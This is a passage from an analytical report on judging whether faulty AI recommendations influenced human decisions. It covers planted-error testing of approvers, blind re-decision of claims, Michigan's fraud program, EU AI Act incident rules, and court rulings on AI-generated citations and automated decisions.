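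Errors can be planted rarely, but testing then takes longer. At one planted error per 100 files, 60 tests require 6,000 files, which is 120 working days for an approver who handles 50 a day. Even at that rate, if 1 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, the tests roughly double the number of errors she sees, which may make her more careful for as long as they continue. That is a good reason to run them, but the office shouldn't assume that her score would hold if they stopped, and should treat a score from frequent tests as an optimistic estimate.

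Deception can damage trust between approvers and the office. The office can remove much of the deception by telling approvers that tests will occur, without saying when, or by revealing each test immediately afterwards. Approvers who fear punishment for missing an error have a reason to reject anything that looks doubtful and to describe the test files to each other. Using the results to improve the system and the training instead would weaken both incentives, but the office would lose a way of dealing with approvers who never read the files.

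Planted errors can also make approvers trust the AI less than it deserves. If an approver sees 20 wrong recommendations in a month and half of them are tests, she may conclude that the system fails twice as often as it does and start to reject sound advice. Even if she is told which ones were tests, she may not fully discount them. Testers could detect this by checking whether she begins to reject more of the correct recommendations among the test cases.

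The hardest objection to answer is that an office can plant only the errors it has thought of. Reusing the system's past mistakes helps, but somebody noticed those mistakes, so they are probably the easier ones to notice. An AI system that starts to misread a new type of weather report will produce errors unlike anything in the test library. The office can add errors that outsiders devise. It can also have reviewers decide a random sample of ordinary files again, blind, which may uncover kinds of error it didn't know about. A good score covers only the kinds of error the office has tested.

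### Test scores and past decisions

A planted-error score describes how an approver tends to respond to certain errors under certain conditions. Suppose a claimant complains about a refusal that followed a faulty recommendation, and the office replies that the approver rejected 57 of 60 planted errors. Before the approver decided, that score would have been a reason to expect her to catch the mistake. But she accepted the recommendation, so her usual success rate is no evidence that she reviewed this claim properly.

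The score doesn't establish that the recommendation misled her either. She might have refused the claim without it, and the three planted errors she accepted don't show whether she would have, because they were in other files. She may also have worked under different conditions, such as 50 files a day when she took the tests in June and 200 when she refused the claim after a storm in March.

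## Reviewing harm after a misleading recommendation

Suppose a claims office discovers in May that its AI system has been misreading reports from six weather stations since January, and telling approvers that no storm had occurred. The approvers' test scores can't show which claimants lost money as a result, so the office has to go back to the decisions themselves. A review could run as follows:

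1. Define the fault, including the version of the system and the dates.
2. Find every decision in which an approver saw the faulty advice.
3. Preserve what she saw, opened and recorded.
4. Have people who see neither the advice nor the first decision decide the claims again.
5. Compare their reversals with their reversals of similar decisions made without the faulty advice.
6. Provide a remedy.
7. Correct the system.

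The sequence combines practices from several fields. The second step resembles how laboratories respond when they find that an instrument has been giving wrong results. They trace the results issued since its last satisfactory check and repeat the tests where they can. Hospital investigators secure records and equipment after an incident, and proposals for investigating AI incidents extend this to logs and software versions. The fourth step uses the same kind of blinding as sequential unmasking in forensic science. The fifth comes from epidemiology, where researchers compare the number of cases of an illness with the number they would have expected anyway. The definition of the fault and the rules for correcting it have counterparts in EU law. Government agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands have had to choose remedies.

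The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts an AI system as malfunctioning if it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance its provider documented. A review needs a narrower definition, because staff can search for "reports from these six stations, 4 January to 11 May" but not for "poor weather summaries". The office should stop displaying the faulty advice immediately and save a copy of the faulty version before anyone repairs it.

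### The search and the evidence

The office should start its search from what approvers saw. Starting from complaints will miss claimants who never suspected a mistake, and looking only at refusals will miss claims where an approver overruled a recommendation to refuse but paid less than she would have without that advice. The office also needs to know whether the software displayed the advice, since a recommendation that nobody opened can't have misled anyone directly.

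Some of the evidence may disappear quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends copying the documents the AI system searches and freezing its configuration, because both can change. If the claims office replaces the faulty weather reports, it may never be able to reproduce the advice. In the paper's example incident, the company using the system can collect these documents, logs, prompts and customer interactions, among other things, but not the model itself. A regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the company provides.

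*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. To judge whether the recommendation influenced the approver, the office also needs the exact text on her screen, a record of which documents and reasons she opened, any first judgement, and the decision letter. It should save the on-screen text because a language model may write something different if run again.

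Keeping all these records puts claimants' privacy at risk, because their files may contain medical or financial details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation has replaced names with codes. The office could limit this risk by keeping full records for a fixed period and extending that period only for decisions under review.

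### Blind re-decision

Reviewers should receive the original documents as they stood on the day of the decision, without the recommendation, the AI's summary, or the approver's decision or letter. If they also see a weather report that arrived a week later, a refusal that was reasonable at the time may look like a mistake. Their answer based on the original documents alone helps to show how the advice affected the decision. The office can then show them later documents and ask for a second answer to help establish what the claimant should receive.

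The office should mix these files with paid claims and with refusals made without the faulty advice. A reviewer who knows that every file is a suspected wrong refusal will probably look for reasons to pay.

Even a well-run blind re-decision doesn't show what the approver would have decided without the advice, because it is made by a different person, who may be more generous or have more time. The office therefore can't treat each reversal as proof that the advice misled the approver. For comparison, it needs to know how often the same reviewers reverse ordinary refusals.

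### Excess reversals

Suppose approvers saw the faulty advice in 120 claims that they refused, and blind reviewers would reverse 54 of those refusals. The same reviewers reverse 15 per cent of comparable refusals made without the faulty advice. At that rate, they would have reversed about 18 of the 120 anyway:

54 − (0.15 × 120) = 36

About 36 reversals are therefore attributable to the fault. If the 15 per cent comes from 400 refusals, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 48. For the estimate to be reliable, those refusals should also concern the same kinds of damage, similar amounts and the same months, since reviewers may disagree more about some claims than others.

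Nobody can tell which 36 of the 54 reversed refusals were due to the fault, because a reviewer may read the file and decide to pay whether the approver refused because of the false weather summary or because she took a strict view of wear and tear. With nothing else to go on, the office could say that each of the 54 has about a two in three chance (36/54) of being due to the fault. The refusal letters may help a little. A refusal that cites only the absence of a storm is more likely to be due to the fault than one that cites an unpaid premium, but the approver may have copied the summary's reason into a refusal she would have made anyway.

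A refusal upheld on review may still have been affected by the AI's advice. On a borderline claim, the approver might have paid without the advice, while a stricter reviewer would refuse. If so, the advice changed the outcome, even though the reviewer agrees with the refusal.

This possibility also makes 36 a low estimate of the number of refusals that the fault caused. Multiplying all 120 claims by 15 per cent treats them as claims that the approver would have refused without the fault, but she would have paid some of them. Let r be the share of these that reviewers would reverse. If they reverse 15 per cent of the others, as before, then:

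refusals caused by the fault = 36 / (r − 0.15)

If reviewers reversed every refusal that the fault caused, there would be about 42. If they reversed 85 per cent, there would be about 51:

| | Refusals | Reversed | Upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would have happened without the fault | 69 | 10 | 59 |
| Caused by the fault | 51 | 44 | 7 |
| Total | 120 | 54 | 66 |

The office observes only the bottom row. The seven affected claimants among the 66 upheld refusals look the same as the other 59.

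### Michigan's fraud findings

The largest comparable review in this report concerned unemployment benefits in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to investigators. The state's unemployment agency first reviewed the cases decided by the program alone. After a member of Congress raised concerns about the cases that involved staff, the agency extended its review to those too, as it announced in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

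The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| Original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

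The agency said it was refunding more than 20.8 million dollars. The second row more closely resembles a person approving an AI recommendation, and its figures imply that about 9,900 fraud findings made with an investigator's involvement later failed review. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the program may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

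The agency reviewed its own decisions and does not describe using blind reviewers or a comparison group. It reports that judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of its decisions in appeals outside the review. The closeness of that figure to the 44 per cent is poor evidence that the program did almost no additional harm, because people choose which decisions to appeal and often bring new facts to the hearing. The 41 per cent also includes decisions that judges only modified.

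The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that reviewers had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a whole quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they had earned nothing. In another 22.5 per cent, reviewers relied on information that the agency got only after the original decision. Those reversals may have been right for the claimant without showing that anyone had made a mistake at the time.

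Averaging left a trace in the file, so the Michigan agency could link individual reversals to it. The claims office can do the same only if its approvers' letters or notes show that they relied on the false weather summary. Even in Michigan, the trace showed that the evidence for fraud was bad, but not whether the claimant had worked in the disputed weeks. The agency resolved that doubt in the claimant's favour by reversing the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

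In the interim figures, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversals, partly because it had never collected many of the penalties. It said in August that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud.

The agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and the Associated Press (2017) reports that a new law required a person to verify every fraud finding. The 44 per cent reversal rate suggests that human verification wouldn't have been enough to prevent wrong findings if the investigator's screen still showed average wages.

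### Remedies for undecidable claims

In the claims office, suppose the average claim is worth 3,000 dollars and reopening one costs the insurer 500. If it requires claimants to show that the advice influenced the decision, suppose also that 12 try and four succeed. The costs would be:

| Remedy | Cost of reopening | Paid to claimants | Who bears the remaining cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reopen all 120 refusals | $60,000 | $162,000 or more | The insurer, which re-examines 66 refusals that reviewers upheld |
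| Reopen the 54 that reviewers reversed | $27,000 | $162,000 | Claimants among the 66 who could have won with new evidence |
| Require claimants to show influence | $6,000 | $12,000 | 50 claimants, who miss about $150,000 |

These figures assume that all 54 reversed claims succeed when the insurer reopens them. The insurer may pass some of its costs on to policyholders through higher premiums.

Requiring claimants to show that the recommendation influenced the decision costs the insurer least, because hardly anyone can do it. Claimants never saw the approver's screen, and even the insurer can't tell which 36 of the 54 were affected. All 54 would qualify if the insurer accepted a two in three chance as enough, but almost none would if it required evidence about the particular decision. How courts assign this burden is a separate matter, but an insurer that chooses its own remedy doesn't have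 to ask customers for proof it couldn't produce itself.

The insurer can reopen and correct all 54 refusals without knowing which ones the advice caused, because reviewers think all 54 claimants should have been paid. The cause still matters if the insurer wants its AI supplier to share the cost, but the group figure of 36 may be enough for that, without identifying the individual claims. The supplier's share would be about 36 × 3,000, or 108,000 dollars.

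One could object that it is unfair for about 18 of the 54 claimants to benefit only because a fault drew attention to their files, while people with equally doubtful refusals elsewhere receive nothing. If the comparison group contained 400 refusals, reviewers also reversed 60 of those, so the insurer knows about them. It should reopen those too, and it has reason to check refusals that nobody has reviewed.

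A cheaper alternative to reopening all 66 upheld refusals is to tell the claimants about the fault and let them ask for a new decision. This leaves out people who don't reply, who may be the least able to deal with an insurer. Reopening every case makes more sense if the fault also corrupted the documents the reviewers used.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to score the risk that students were falsely claiming the higher grant for those living away from home. PwC found that the system had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, and the government chose to refund everyone who had been fined. Civil servants had contributed to the discrimination by how they chose whom to investigate, for example by checking more in areas with many immigrants, Dutch News (2024) reports. Reviewing each file would therefore have meant separating the algorithm's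 influence from theirs. According to Algorithm Audit, which examined the process, the national statistics office later supplied data on students' origins at each stage of the checks, but only for groups. Such data can reveal discrimination but can't identify which students would otherwise have escaped a fine.

The refund covers everyone DUO had fined since 2012, about 10,000 people (Erasmus Magazine, *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*). The minister said he wanted to spare students a legal minefield and to learn from the repayments after an earlier scandal over child benefits (Dutch News, *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*, 2024). The refunds are expected to cost 47 million euros and their administration another 14 million (NL Times, *Government to refund over 10,000 students over discriminatory DUO fraud checks*), or about 4,700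 and 1,400 euros per student. Taxpayers pay for both, and some of the refunds presumably go to students who did break the rules. The administrative cost suggests that a remedy can be expensive to carry out even when it requires no individual proof.

### Hindsight and blame

Reviewers can also judge the approver unfairly, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Suppose 100 files contain a gap in the weather record, and the advice is wrong in five of them. A reviewer who starts with the five wrong refusals finds the gap in all five and may call it an obvious warning, but the approver also saw the same gap in 95 files where the advice was right.

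The size of the loss can also distort the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer may call an approver careless for a quick check when a family couldn't afford to repair its roof, but excuse the same check when the claim was for a fence.

Blind re-decision is a poor test of whether the approver was careless, because the reviewers never saw the misleading advice. Investigators of hospital and aviation accidents sometimes use a substitution test, in which they consider whether a comparable colleague would have acted the same way in the same circumstances. The office can run this as a planted-error test by giving other approvers the original file and the faulty recommendation without telling them about the fault. If eight of ten accept the recommendation, the first approver's acceptance is weak evidence that she was careless. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate of the acceptance rate, with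 a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 97 per cent, so the office should use more approvers if it can.

An approver has almost no chance of catching some faults. If she receives only the AI's summary, she can't notice that it contradicts a weather report she has never seen. Other faults are detectable but hard to spot. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed most of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. An office that disciplined everyone who missed such an error would punish most of its staff for ordinary performance.

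Blame can still fall on the approver, because her name is on the refusal and retraining her is cheaper than replacing the system. If a dozen approvers made the same mistake on the same kind of claim, faulty advice is a more likely explanation than a dozen separate lapses. Punishing them would also give approvers a reason to keep quiet about errors they notice later. This doesn't excuse an approver who had the weather report but never opened it, which is one reason to keep a record of what she opened. Even then, the office should check how many of her colleagues open the report and whether her workload left her time to read it.

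### EU rules on logs and incident reports

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop high-risk AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. High-risk uses include decisions about credit, recruitment and public benefits. For insurance, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so a system that assesses storm claims is probably not high-risk. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human approves its recommendations, according to draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

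Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for a review like Michigan's, which in 2017 was still examining decisions from 2013. The articles also don't expressly require a copy of the approver's screen, so an office could comply and still not know what the approver saw.

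These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the regulation's publication date as 24 July. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

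Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established that a causal link between its system and the incident is at least reasonably likely. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Re-deciding several hundred files blind would usually take longer than these limits allow, but the provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the Commission's draft guidance, such alterations include changes to log files, and deployers should tell the provider about a serious incident within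 24 hours.

The start date of this duty is less clear. The Omnibus keeps Article 73's original date of 2 August 2026 but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. In practice, few providers can probably be held to the reporting duty before December 2027.

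Even then, many wrong decisions won't count as serious incidents. The Act limits the term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft guidance, breaches of fundamental rights laws count only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Thirty-six unpaid storm claims would probably not qualify, even if the system were high-risk, but a benefits system that disadvantaged an ethnic group might.

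Under the draft guidance, an AI system can cause harm through a person's decision. One of its examples is a doctor who misses a condition because the system wrongly rated the patient as low-risk. The guidance also excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors. People in experiments often follow plausible but wrong recommendations, so doing so is hardly unexpected, but the exclusion gives a provider a reason to blame the approver.

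## What courts and regulators accept as proof of independent judgement

Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide whether a person really made a decision that involved an AI system. They look at what the person says, when she consulted the AI, and whether her reasons still hold without the faulty material, because they rarely have evidence from a randomised trial or a blind re-decision. Most of the court cases described here concern judges, who have to give reasons that other judges can review. An approver in a claims office usually leaves a much less detailed record.

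### The decider's own statement

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone should go to prison or how severe a sentence should be.

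The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his COMPAS risk assessment. He imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement. When Loomis asked to be sentenced again, the judge said that without the COMPAS scores the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He said that the other factors had already pointed to prison and that the scores had only reinforced them.

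The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and upheld the sentence. It concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, and found his statement consistent with the sentencing transcript, in which he had discussed the offence, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. The transcript is better evidence than the later statement, because the judge gave those reasons before anyone had challenged the sentence. But he also included the risk assessment in the transcript among his reasons for refusing probation.

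Both accounts could be true. If Loomis's record was enough to rule out probation, a high score could have made the judge more confident without changing the sentence. But the judge compared the sentence only with the one he would have given without any score. He did not discuss what sentence he would have given if COMPAS had rated Loomis low-risk, which would also matter if the high score was wrong.

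Loomis also made it easier for the court to avoid the question of influence. His lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Loomis argued that judges should never consider the scores at all. That is a question of law, so the court could reject his argument without establishing how much the scores had affected this judge.

In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis objected that COMPAS takes gender into account, but he failed because he could not show that the judge had relied on gender. Evidence about many decisions might not meet this standard. In the earlier example in which faulty advice raised the error rate from 15 to 40 per cent, the chance that it caused a particular error was at least 62.5 per cent. That would be enough under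 a "more likely than not" standard, but "clear and convincing" requires more, although it has no fixed percentage.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required judges who consider COMPAS in future cases to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The scores must also come with written warnings, including that the developer keeps its method secret and that nobody had yet validated the scores on Wisconsin's population. The requirement to give other reasons lets an appeal court check whether those reasons are good enough, but it doesn't show whether the judge would have found them equally convincing before seeing the score.

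Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack said that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. This distinction makes influence part of the legal test, but the only way she offered to detect it was to read the judge's explanation. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence on the record. She added that the Supreme Court had itself struggled to understand COMPAS. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the court's questions, and the court had refused a brief from the developer.

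Abrahamson's requirement would make it harder to use a score without thinking and would give an appeal court more to review, but it wouldn't show that the score had no effect. A judge can describe a score's weaknesses accurately and still be influenced by it, as the judges in the experiments described earlier were influenced by information they had themselves ruled inadmissible.

### The time of consultation

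*Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, concerns a judge who included answers from ChatGPT in a judgment. A mother had sued her son's health insurer because it would not waive the fees for his autism therapies. A municipal court ruled in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed. The appeal judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023. His judgment included four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers. He asked, among other things, whether an autistic child is exempt from the fees and whether courts should grant such claims.

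The Corte Constitucional examined on its own initiative whether a judge or an AI had decided the appeal. Part of its evidence was the order of the judgment. The judge had set out his position, the constitutional provisions and a 2016 precedent with very similar facts, and had concluded that the fees were a barrier to the child's care, before announcing that he would use AI to extend his arguments. He also said under oath that he had made the decision himself, by traditional methods, and had used ChatGPT only as a working tool.

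The court found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, essentially because he had reasoned through the case and decided it before consulting the tool. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's courts, adds in its guide to the ruling that a decision made by an AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid and violates the right to due process.

But the layout of a judgment shows only the order in which the judge presented his reasons. A judge could ask ChatGPT first, adopt its answer, and then write conventional reasoning to put in front of it. A dated draft or the time of the chat would be better evidence, as a locked first judgement would be in a claims office. The judge testified that he had decided first, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

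The case contained other evidence that ChatGPT had not affected the outcome. The municipal court had already ruled for the mother on the fees, and the 2016 precedent had exempted a child in much the same position. A judge who followed both would probably have upheld the ruling with or without ChatGPT. But the court was mainly concerned with who had done the reasoning.

The Corte Constitucional still criticised how the judge had used ChatGPT. Its own tests showed that the answers varied with context, such as whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student, so copying out the questions and answers was only a partial disclosure. ChatGPT had also named the wrong law as the source of the exemption, and the judge had included this error in his judgment. The court therefore found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, but it left the decision valid.

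The ruling also allows judges to ask a general-purpose chatbot descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, if they check the answers, but forbids them to ask how to resolve the case. The appeal judge had mostly asked forbidden questions. The judgment stood because there was evidence that he had decided the case before using the chatbot, but this did not excuse how he had used it.

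### Correct reasons and invented precedents

Neither the Wisconsin nor the Colombian decision depended on material that an AI had invented. In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, India, cited four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist when she rejected objections to a court-appointed commissioner's report on a disputed plot of land. The Indian Express' *AI ‘hallucination’ again in a court order, SC talks of ‘institutional concern’* (2026) reports that she admitted she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed its answers were genuine and had not checked the citations.

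The Andhra Pradesh High Court accepted that the trial judge had acted in good faith and upheld her order in January 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Supreme Court issues warning for AI-generated case laws*, the High Court held that invented citations do not make an order invalid if its legal principles are correct. The trial judge had reasoned that a commissioner's report only assists the court, and that the parties can challenge it at trial through evidence and cross-examination. If that is settled law, another judge would probably also have rejected the objections to the report.

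This approach works best when the law allows only one answer. If a policy lapsed before the storm, an approver who correctly refused the claim would very likely have done so without the faulty advice. The approach works much less well when the decider has discretion. Loomis faced a maximum of seventeen and a half years, so the law allowed many sentences besides the one he received. Showing that a sentence is within the legal range doesn't show that the advice had no effect on its length.

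The petitioners took the case to the Supreme Court of India. In its order of 27 February 2026 in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the Court said that a decision based on invented judgments is misconduct, "not an error in the decision making". It barred the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report while the case was pending, and asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond. The order does not discuss whether the trial judge would have reached the same decision without the citations.

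That order was not a final ruling. The Indian Express' *Fake judgments, AI 'hallucinations'* reports that at a later hearing the judges asked the Bar Council, without making a formal order, to set up a committee of experts, and listed the case for 26 May. The case appears to have had no final decision by early October 2026.

On 2 July, the same two judges gave a clearer answer in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). They set aside a tribunal's decision to admit Essel Infraprojects to insolvency proceedings, along with the appeal decision that had upheld it. Mint's *Supreme Court quashes Essel insolvency order* reports that some of the judgments the tribunal cited did not exist, and others were real but were cited with invented paragraphs. Checking only that the cited cases existed would have missed the invented paragraphs.

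The judges declared that a decision affected by invented precedent, even indirectly, is not a decision in law. Even "an iota" of invented material is enough, according to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Catastrophic’: Supreme Court warns against unregulated AI use in rulings*. The judges said the rule does not affect the rightful use of AI. Because it concerns invented material presented as precedent, it doesn't settle what should happen when an AI summary misstates the facts of a case.

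An American appeal court reached a similar result but did not announce as broad a rule. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife in Georgia asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had not been properly notified of it. The court refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared and that cited two cases that did not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer 2,500 dollars, partly because his appeal brief contained more false citations. The judge who signed the order was much like an approver who accepts a draft without checking its sources.

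### Harmless error

Appeal courts don't normally overturn a decision because of every mistake in it. In the United States, they usually apply harmless-error review, which means asking whether the mistake mattered to the result. This is close to the question of whether faulty advice changed a decision, and the answer often depends on who has to prove it:

| Type of error | Who has the burden | What they must show |
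| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error in California | The person appealing | A reasonable chance of a better result without the error |
| Most constitutional errors in a criminal trial | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt, the error did not contribute to the verdict |
| Structural error, such as a biased judge | Nobody | Nothing, because the court reverses automatically |

California's test comes from *People v. Watson* (1956). Under later cases, a reasonable chance can be less than 50 per cent. The rule for constitutional errors comes from *Chapman v. California* (1967), in which the US Supreme Court put the burden on the party that had benefited from the error.

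Suppose courts applied these tests to a wrong refusal in the claims office. If there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance that faulty advice caused the refusal, the claimant would meet California's test and the insurer would fail the test for constitutional errors. If the chance could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent, the insurer would still fail, but the claimant might not meet California's test. Courts seldom have such figures, so they have to judge the advice's likely effect from the record.

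Courts can also test for that effect in different ways. In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that the test for constitutional errors is whether the verdict actually given was "surely unattributable to the error". It is not enough that a jury would surely have convicted without the error. The Indian High Court's approach resembles the one *Sullivan* rejected, because the court upheld the order on grounds that could support it without asking what had led the judge to make it.

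### Whether invented authority should always void a decision

The best argument for the Indian Supreme Court's rule of automatic reversal is that the losing party can hardly ever prove that invented cases influenced the judge. The party doesn't know what the judge searched for or when, and the judge may not know how much the cases affected the decision. A rule that required proof would therefore leave most such decisions in place. Automatic reversal also gives judges and lawyers a strong reason to check their sources. And a party can't argue properly against a precedent that doesn't exist, so the hearing may have been unfair even if the result was right.

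But the rule can penalise people who did nothing wrong. A claimant who would have won before any judge would have to go through the case again if the judgment contained one invented citation on a point nobody disputed. In the Essel case, almost two years passed between the tribunal's decision in August 2024 and the order to start again. A lawyer who expects to lose could also abuse the rule by putting an invented precedent in his argument, hoping that the judge will repeat it and the case will have to be heard again.

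Deciding a case again doesn't guarantee an independent decision either. Mint reports that the Essel case went back to the same tribunal for a fresh decision. If the tribunal's members know the earlier outcome, they may be inclined to reach it again and support it with real citations. A new decision by people who don't know the earlier outcome would be better evidence, but that is hard to arrange when the earlier decision is public.

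A court could instead cancel the decision unless the party defending it shows that the invented material was plainly irrelevant to the result. This would help a claimant keep a judgment that contains one stray citation, and the person harmed by the invented material would not have to prove that it influenced the judge. But the parties would argue more about whether it did, which the Indian rule avoids. I think the extra argument is justified where a new hearing would delay money or care that someone urgently needs, but less so where the invented precedent concerned the main point in dispute.

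Draft rules that India's Supreme Court released in June 2026 would allow AI for legal research and drafting but prohibit it in judicial decision-making, Mint reports. The trial judge in Vijayawada used AI for research, which the draft would permit, but failed to verify the results. A ban on AI decision-making would not by itself have prevented her mistake.

Invented precedents can also affect administrative decisions. In October 2025, the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment that had relied on fictitious precedents to add over 220 million rupees to a company's income. Compared with a judge, a tax official who signs an assessment is more like a claims approver, and will often give fewer reasons for the decision, which leaves a court less to examine.

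### Easier proof against developers

A person harmed by faulty advice may sue the system's developer instead of challenging the decision. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier.

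If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. The court must also presume causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

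Suppose an AI system wrongly marks a scan as clear and a doctor sends the patient home with an untreated aneurysm that later causes harm. If the patient proves that the system was defective, and the harm is typical of such a mistake, the burden of proof on causation would shift from the patient to the developer. The developer could then try to prove that the doctor would have missed the aneurysm anyway. It can't reduce its liability to the patient merely because the doctor's own mistake contributed to the harm.

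The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help most claimants whose insurer refused to pay them. A householder who loses 3,000 dollars because an approver followed a faulty recommendation would have to rely on her insurance contract or other law.

### Decisions that draw strongly on a score

Regulators often consider a whole decision-making process, where influence can be easier to judge. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the article by having an employee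 approve every decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU made independent judgement harder to prove in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

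The court's test examines the score's influence on a general practice. The court didn't need to establish whether this bank would have refused this woman without the score. The evidence was also closer to showing that banks' decisions agreed with the score than that banks relied on it, since some customers' income and debts might have led banks to refuse them anyway. The court did not have to allow for this possibility, which makes its test usable but less precise than a comparison with decisions made without the score.

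If a supplier's fraud score leads a claims office to refuse nearly every flagged claim, the same reasoning could make the score an automated decision, even though an approver signs each refusal. Where the GDPR allows such a decision under its contract or consent exceptions, the claimant can explain her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. These rights help, but the person who intervenes may see the same fraud score the approver saw.

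### Meaningful human involvement

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that set criteria for human involvement. The involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automated result without actually influencing the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated.

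The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, similarly expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

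In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court held that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The lack of evidence counted against the company, whereas in Wisconsin it would have counted against the defendant.

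These criteria mainly concern the person's influence on the outcome, and much less the system's influence on the person. Both can be present in the same decision. In the earlier anchoring example, the approver raised a recommended payment from 2,500 dollars to 3,300, but would have paid 4,000 without advice. If she had read the file, a regulator could reasonably find her involvement meaningful, because she had the authority to change the recommendation and made a real difference to the result.

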